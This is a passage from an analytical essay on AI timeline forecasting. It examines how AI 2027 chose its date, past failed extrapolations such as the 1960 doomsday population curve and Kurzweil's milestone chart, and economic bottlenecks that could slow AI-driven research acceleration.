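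*AI 2027* probably didn't get its date this way. Kokotajlo's overall median supplied the date at the outset, so nobody had to build it up from steps. Writers are at greater risk if they have no overall forecast to compare their story with.

The remedy is to simulate whole futures and then choose one from the middle. AI Futures Project did this in its reply to titotal. It kept only the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in the model's median month, calculated the median horizon among them for every month, and picked the run that stayed closest to those medians. This gives a single consistent path whose arrival date is the median of all the runs.

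### A story that was hard to move

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the stretch up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

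The denial is about the ending, not the date. Kokotajlo has said that his median forecast set the date, and that median was 2027 when Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The team worked on the story and the forecasts in parallel for months. Romeo Dean's estimates of computing power were ready early and went straight into the story, where Lifland found them easy to adjust. The forecasts of when coding would be automated came later. Lifland told AXRP that they mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. He estimated that the team put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario.

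Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 about two months before publication. He later explained that it was too late to rewrite the story with every event delayed by a year, and that the change would hardly have affected its implications. He also said that the team would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model could therefore have led the team to reject 2027, but was unlikely to lead them to shift the date by a year. Many readers assumed it had a larger role. The amount of rewriting required made the team even less likely to reject the date.

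The authors did disclose at publication, in a footnote on the front page, that their medians were somewhat later than the story. Setting a story in the most likely year is also defensible. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked at two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, which both showed a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. A story set at the peak would be four years earlier than the median without misrepresenting anyone's view.

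But readers remember the date in the title. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's median and reported a much longer delay than the change in the forecasters' views justified. AI Futures Project responded with the dated record of medians quoted at the start of this section. If a writer keeps such a record alongside a scenario from the first day, readers can see when the author's forecast no longer matches the scenario's dates. A writer could also count months from the milestone instead of from a calendar date, so that a changed forecast would require little more than a new starting date.

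### When one person's methods agree

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the guesses behind them are independent. Suppose that each of three methods could reasonably give any date within the same three-year window. Three unconnected guesses would all land within six months of one another only about 7% of the time, so their agreement would be impressive. If the guesses all come from one person with a strong sense of when coding will be automated, we should expect them to agree, and their agreement is little evidence about AI.

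The forecasters wrote in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. They also said that Lifland was an exception, because he had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

Avoiding the final calculation helps less than it might seem to, because with only three inputs, an experienced forecaster can tell roughly which way each one will push the date. The methods also share a model, including its assumptions about computing power and about AI speeding up research. Each method sets the level of ability at which coding is automated, and the model calculates when AI will reach that level. An error in the shared assumptions would move all three dates together.

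Differences between forecasters are a better guide to the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder were more than two years apart, although both used the same three methods. The medians include adjustments made outside the model, but the gap suggests that the date depends more on who chooses the inputs than on which trend they extend.

A stronger test would give each method to a different person and keep the results secret until everyone had finished. The original forecast came closest to this when FutureSearch made its own estimates of the gaps between RE-Bench and real work. FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, four years later than Lifland's from the same method.

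### Why a detailed story seems likely

Readers can add to the effect, because a detailed story tends to seem more probable than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

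Imagining an event can have a similar effect even without an added cause. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others that Gerald Ford had. Carroll reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people then thought the result they had imagined was more likely.

These exercises were short, so they don't show how much a scenario that runs month by month for several years moves its readers. But the direction of the effect is clear enough, and *AI 2027* relied on something like it. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". That is a fair aim if readers had been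 dismissing short timelines only because they couldn't picture them, but the story would make a wrong date feel just as plausible.

titotal suspected that the combination of a gripping story with research that looked rigorous was what made *AI 2027* spread. AI Futures Project replied that it had never claimed the certainty of physics, and it added a notice to the timelines forecast saying that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

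The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a remedy in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). They had people explain how one outcome might come about, which made that outcome seem more likely to them. The bias was smaller when people also explained a second outcome. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

*AI 2027* has two endings, and Lifland told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings branch off from the same events in 2027, so they differ in outcome and not in when the superhuman coder arrives. The team also offered prizes for rival scenarios, and titotal wrote one, *Slopworld*, about a future with mediocre AI, though titotal said it wasn't a forecast. For doubts about the date, the most useful companion would be an equally detailed story by the same team in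 which the superhuman coder arrives in 2035.

### Slow forecasts have the same freedoms

Someone who expects slow progress can choose the bottom right-hand cell of the table, which gives September 2034. They can also choose a logistic curve with a low ceiling, as in the fit by Ge and colleagues, which AI progress exceeded within months. Or they can list many steps that must all succeed. If each has an 80% chance, five steps give a 33% chance of success and ten give 11%, so splitting the same path into finer steps makes the event look less likely. The calculation is valid only if the forecaster raises the later probabilities to account for the earlier successes, which is easy to forget.

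Slow forecasts have also contained large errors. Kokotajlo recalls that Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, had a median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI that was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 uses. Kokotajlo told Sanders he thought this was far too high. An estimate that high would push the predicted date back in almost any forecast, whatever the trend in capabilities.

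General caution can also favour a late date. In 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. That suspicion may be sensible, but it isn't evidence about AI. By April 2025 his median was 2031. He still adds time for whatever his models leave out. In 2025 this moved his median for the superhuman coder from December 2028, the model's median, to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. But no formula sets the size of this allowance, so a forecaster can make it large enough to reach a preferred date. Writing down its size before running the model would help too.

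titotal declined to offer any date, arguing that precise forecasts only encourage overconfidence, and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland likes the advice but doubts that anyone can follow it without some rough probabilities. His example is a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. To ignore AGI as too speculative is to assume that it is far away. To avoid every long commitment because the future is uncertain is to assume that it may be close. Either way the decision contains a forecast, and because nobody has written it down, nobody can check it.

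## What became of earlier curves that pointed to a dramatic date?

One written forecast wrongly predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

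Here $t$ is the year and $N$ is the number of people. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, on which the population doubles each time the time left until late 2026 halves. The curve typically differed from the data by only about 7% over nearly two thousand years.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
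| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

The formula came from an assumption about how people differ from other animals. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. This produces an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and so work together against nature. They reasoned that larger populations do this better, so the growth rate should rise with the population.

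For most of history, population growth sped up as the population got larger. The economist David Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mostly led to more people, not richer people, and more people had more ideas. In the last century or so, this pattern ended. Living standards rose in most of the world and women had fewer children. The population's growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until its predicted date, which is 1.7% for 1968 and 14% for 2020.

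The population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s, about 25 years after its growth rate had started to fall, so anyone who compared only the population's size with the curve would have noticed the failure late. The growth rate was the better thing to watch, because a falling rate in a rising population contradicts the assumption behind the formula.

The three authors gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking margins made the date look more certain as the evidence grew, but all the margins assume that the formula is right and will stay right. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, suggests that they probably chose the date somewhat informally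 and then fitted the other numbers around it, since a full fit would have been hard in the age of the slide rule.

The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and Roodman takes the choice of Friday the 13th as a sign that its authors were joking. They wanted governments to bring families down to just over two children, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. Birth rates fell a long way in many countries that never imposed such taxes.

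### The same curve for the world economy

Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought it reflected people's capacity to innovate better than population did. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

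If $Y$ is output, the core of the model is

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^B.$$

The left side is the growth rate. If $B$ is zero, the growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If $B$ is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger and the curve ends in a finite-time singularity, as the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* does. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ was 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

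Roodman then added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, with mathematics similar to that used to price stock options. He hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible instead of inevitable, but it made almost no difference. With 2019 as the starting point, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was about 1 in $10^{69}$.

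Those odds hold only inside the model. The date itself moves a good deal with the data, as Roodman showed by fitting the model to different series:

| Data | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
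| Another economist's estimates of output, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

When Roodman's model was fitted to data up to 2000, it put the explosion 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it still put it 28 years away. We would expect this if growth had stopped speeding up, and Roodman's own test also suggests that it had. He fitted the model only to the data before each point and checked where the next value fell among the simulated futures. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied, but every value since 1990 was in the low part of the simulated range.

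Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He reads a singularity as a sign that the model has left out something that is about to matter, perhaps the time new ideas take to spread, or natural resources. When he added resources that production uses up to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries of growth make it look, and that if the long pattern continues there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He accepts that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future.

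I find it hard to get a date out of this, and the growth theory gives a reason not to try.

 

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* says that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so growth can keep accelerating only if higher output leads to more people. It did for thousands of years, until richer societies moved to smaller families. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that this theory explains both the long acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth per person in the leading economies. Under the same theory, growth could accelerate again if AI could do human work, because economies could then turn output into more workers. The case for an explosion therefore depends on what AI can do, which can't be determined from 12,000 years of output figures.

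### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "Singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, for 2045. One of the book's best-known charts plots milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

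A list of milestones can produce that line even if the pace of change never varied. Suppose that someone picks about two milestones from each tenfold stretch of the past: two from between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, two from between 10,000 and 1,000, and so on. Each milestone is then about 3.2 times as far back as the next. If one happened $x$ years ago and the ratio is $r$, the next happened $x/r$ years ago, so the gap between them is

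$$x - \frac{x}{r} = x\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(\text{gap}) = \log x + \log\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

which is a straight line with slope 1. People easily choose this way without meaning to, because they know far more about recent centuries than about remote ones. The line always points to the date when someone drew up the list. A scholar with the same habit in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

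In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that epoch-making inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, that the chart was only meant to show past acceleration, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. His reply is a fair defense of the date, which rested mainly on the growth of computing power, but the choice of milestones could also have produced the past acceleration.

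The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already questioned such trends in 2000 in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*. Its introduction raises the question of whether they only connect arbitrarily chosen points. Kurzweil answered this objection in his book with 15 lists of milestones, which he described as independent.

The physicist Theodore Modis recognised Kurzweil's data. According to *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), the data came from two of Modis's own articles, for which he had gathered 14 lists. One list was his own guesses, and another had arrived without dates, so he had added them himself. Both relied heavily on the other twelve. Only one of the 14 covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of 13 of the others.

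Even 15 independent lists wouldn't have answered the objection, because averaging removes individual quirks but not a habit everyone shares. Population and output are better evidence of acceleration, since researchers can at least try to estimate the same quantity in every period.

### The White House's cubic fit

A badly chosen curve can also fail within ten days. On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States. It showed three projections by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research group at the University of Washington, and a red dotted line labelled "cubic fit". That line dropped to zero deaths by 15 May, as Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020) reported, but the count for that day was 1,491.

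Kevin Hassett, an adviser to President Trump, had made the line with a standard spreadsheet function. A cubic has the form

$$a + bt + ct^2 + dt^3.$$

As $t$ grows, the last term outweighs the others, so every cubic eventually shoots up or plunges. This one plunged, but nothing about the disease made it do so. The economist Justin Wolfers told Vice that doctors were finding about 20,000 new cases a day and that people could take around two weeks to die after catching the virus, neither of which the curve took into account. Many of those who would die in mid-May were therefore already ill.

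*What were they thinking?* (2020), a post on a social-science blog, reproduced the cubic fit and tested whether a cubic was the right choice. Adding a fourth power of time improved the fit significantly and made the curve fall more slowly from its peak. The post warned against using either version for prediction.

Hassett and the Council's chair, Tomas Philipson, both said the line was not a forecast, and Philipson called it data smoothing. But the chart extended the line into the future alongside three real forecasts, and it looked most like the IHME's projection of 5 April, which was for 150 to 200 deaths a day in mid-May. The IHME's newest projection, from 4 May, was for about 1,500, which was almost exactly right. Jason Furman, who had chaired the Council under President Obama, accused its staff of choosing the formula to get the result they wanted. Their motive can't be proved from the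 chart, but the line did make the most accurate projection look too pessimistic.

### Forecasts that kept levelling off

Modis thought that Kurzweil's exponentials would all turn into S-curves, and his own S-curves show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He allowed for much more growth later, once poorer countries had the infrastructure. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

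The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the same kind of mistake about solar power for much longer. In 2000 it expected the world to have a total of 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020. The world later installed roughly that much in a single year, according to Energy Bulletin. In the main scenario of the IEA's 2015 outlook, yearly installations stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035. The 2018 edition projected that they would fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Actual installations in 2023 were several times that amount.

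According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected roughly flat yearly installations. Flat installations make total capacity grow in a straight line, whereas in exponential growth yearly installations grow at the same percentage rate as the total. So each new edition showed the exponential growth ending at about the time of publication, while Kurzweil's milestones came closer together as they neared the present.

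These figures came from a scenario built on government policies, so some of the error arose because governments later did more than they had announced. New policies also contributed to the IEA's largest upward revision. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, reported that the agency's forecast for the growth of renewables had risen by 76% since 2020. But if chance or policy surprises were the only causes, some forecasts should have been too high, whereas the solar forecasts were consistently too low for two decades.

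A study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those of solar were far too low. Steady growth is a reasonable default assumption for a huge, mature system, but a poor one for a technology whose costs are falling quickly.

### How long do technology trends last?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people tend to forget the curves that were right. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, took a more systematic approach, with data on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed.

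Of the six formulas they tested, the best was Wright's law, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A general version of Moore's law, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The two are hard to separate. If cost is $c = Ax^{-w}$, where $x$ is total production, and production grows exponentially as $x = x_0e^{gt}$, then

$$c = Ax_0^{-w}e^{-wgt},$$

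which is Moore's law. They part only when production stops growing at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one overshoots, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

Nagy and colleagues report in their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5% a year. The logarithmic error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast cost and the real cost. If its square root grows steadily, forecasting twice as far ahead makes the error four times as large.

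Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the margin around such a forecast should be, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with a steady drift $\mu$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The random shock $n_t$ changes every later value, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. On an ordinary trend line, by contrast, a bad year has no lasting effect. Let $K$ be the typical size of a yearly shock, $m$ the number of yearly changes in the data and $\tau$ the number of years ahead. The shocks still to come add $K^2\tau$ to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its own variance is $K^2/m$, and over $\tau$ years this adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. The total is

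$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

If the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, the error in the drift makes up half of the variance. If it looks twice as far ahead, the share rises to two-thirds. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for runs of good or bad years.

Rates of price change differ enormously between technologies. After inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal showed no long-term trend in 150 years, and electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. Some trends broke, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting became useless. Using data on all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

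*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied trend-based methods, tested on the history of more than 50 technologies, to the whole energy system. It estimated that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars. Most earlier energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables. Trend-based methods can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgement and data-driven models on six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than those that occurred.

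This record favours extending a measured trend over assuming that it will stop next year, but it offers less support for a dated AI milestone. These studies covered products with a price, and long price records exist mostly for products that survived. The forecasts were also of prices, not of when a technology would start to do a new kind of work. The formulas were mostly plain exponentials or power laws, although Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

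The variance formula still gives a rough idea of how much slope error matters in AI forecasts. METR's first series of time horizons covered six years, from 2019 to 2025. If horizons behaved like these costs, half the variance of a forecast for 2031 would come from error in the measured slope, even if the underlying trend never changed.

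## Which bottlenecks does a plain extrapolation leave out?

Even a perfectly measured trend can mislead when it is extended, because the inputs that produced it were growing too. Time horizons lengthened in years when AI companies were buying far more chips and hiring far more people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Extending the line assumes that this growth will continue, so it leaves out bottlenecks, which are inputs that slow down and hold back the rest.

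Slower growth in training compute can delay a forecast by years. Suppose that time horizons depend on effective compute, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better software triples what each unit of compute achieves every year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute then supplies 58% of the growth. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs while software improved at the old rate, a doubling time of 4.5 months would lengthen to almost 11. The 9.4 doublings needed to get from a time horizon of 15 minutes to one of a working month would then take more than eight years instead of three and a half.

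Software probably wouldn't keep improving at the old rate either, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. They also cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software progress had been faster for the largest models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Some improvements may therefore pay off only if training runs keep growing. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

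$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic reading: researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected ever larger models, and they might have found others if computing power had been scarce.

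Data is another input that could run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but companies can keep buying or generating practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Other researchers think that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

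Experiments also take time. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if AI supplied abundant research labour. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. More chips would shorten the wait, but some steps have to happen in order. If a training run takes three months and each one depends on the results of the last, a company can complete only four a year, however many researchers it has.

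### A hundred times the researchers

How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one for research uses computing power $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

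The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of computing power, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. Let both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and output also starts at 1. With perfect substitutes, output is simply the average of the two inputs, 50.5. Under Cobb–Douglas it is the square root of 100, or 10. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is $-1$ and

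$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 1.98.$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if labour keeps growing without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
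| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

For a forecast of the next few years, how far the elasticity is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. Debates about AI research often treat 1 as the dividing line because output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is lower. But at 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original output, and a hundredfold rise in labour raises output to three-quarters of what it would be under Cobb–Douglas, where the elasticity is 1. At 0.5, the same rise in labour only about doubles output.

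### The part that AI can't do

Tasks within a job can hold each other back in the same way. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa's uplift formula is the case in which $s$ is infinite, so AI that does 95% of a job can make the whole job at most 20 times as fast. If AI does its share only 10 times as fast as a person, the whole job is about 7 times as fast.

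The cap applies only while the human share stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between technology that gets more AI research work out of each chip and technology that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. More work per chip raises $s$, which soon stops helping, whereas a smaller human share raises the cap. So a forecaster who cites the cap also has to say how quickly AI will learn to do the remaining tasks. By design, the paper's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether that need would stop the process.

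### When does AI research accelerate itself?

AI that does research helps to produce better AI, which then does more research. Whether this loop speeds up depends on a race between the extra research and the rising difficulty of new ideas. Let $A$ now stand for software efficiency. A standard model of innovation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

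The right-hand equation gives the growth rate. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows as $A$ rises. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took ever more research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study of AI software also implies that progress wouldn't accelerate without further feedback, such as AI contributing to the research.

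If AI replaces the researchers, more efficient software lets a company run more copies of it on the same chips. $L$ then grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 7% faster if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 7% slower if $\beta$ is 0.7, a difference in $\beta$ that researchers could barely measure.

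This version assumes that extra labour can fully make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, $\lambda$ counts for only half as much, and growth slows in both examples. If labour and computing power are complements, extra labour eventually stops helping, and growth can explode only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a negative $\beta$ fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

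Cunningham and colleagues tried to check the condition against data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure ability. They assumed that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more software efficiency, because research inputs and software efficiency had each grown about threefold a year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by $x$%, the extra effort eventually adds $0.065x$ points. The loop sustains itself only if that is more than one point, so $x$ must be above about 15.

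They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true return may well have been lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which the return was rising, and the latest points may have added much more than the first ones.

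Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total computing power needed. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations "growth spurts", and a forecaster who fits a superexponential curve during one would predict a date that is far too early.

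### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether computing power and labour are substitutes. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula above implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

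where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of a unit of computing power. If wages double relative to computing power and the company responds by using four times as much computing power per employee, $\sigma$ is 2.

Their first estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58. At that value, with equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour would increase research output about 35-fold. For the second estimate, they measured experiments in units of a full-size training run, reasoning that a company learns more from tests close to the size of its best model. This gave a $\sigma$ of $-0.10$. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

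The two answers differ because computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive because full-size training runs grew so quickly. Wages became a smaller part of companies' costs over the same period. Computing power therefore looks like a substitute for labor, because companies bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that the share they spent on wages fell. Experiments look like a complement to labor, because companies didn't switch to people when experiments became more expensive by comparison.

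The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. It also puts almost the same variable on both sides of the regression, so the excellent fit (an $R^2$ of 0.98) offers little reassurance. The first estimate relies on better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result so drastically.

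The first estimate isn't stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, although this one moved the elasticity from above 1 to below 1. The change matters less than that suggests, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 still turns a hundredfold rise in labour into a sevenfold rise in output, and the ceiling on output is more than 300 times its starting level.

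Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes giving teams inside AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

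In November 2026 Cotra worked in the opposite direction, estimating the speed-up in labour from a speed-up in results. Cotra started from the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Let $g_T$ and $g_A$ be the growth rates of the two parts of effective compute, training compute and software efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. If software alone doubles the overall pace, its own growth has to rise by a factor of

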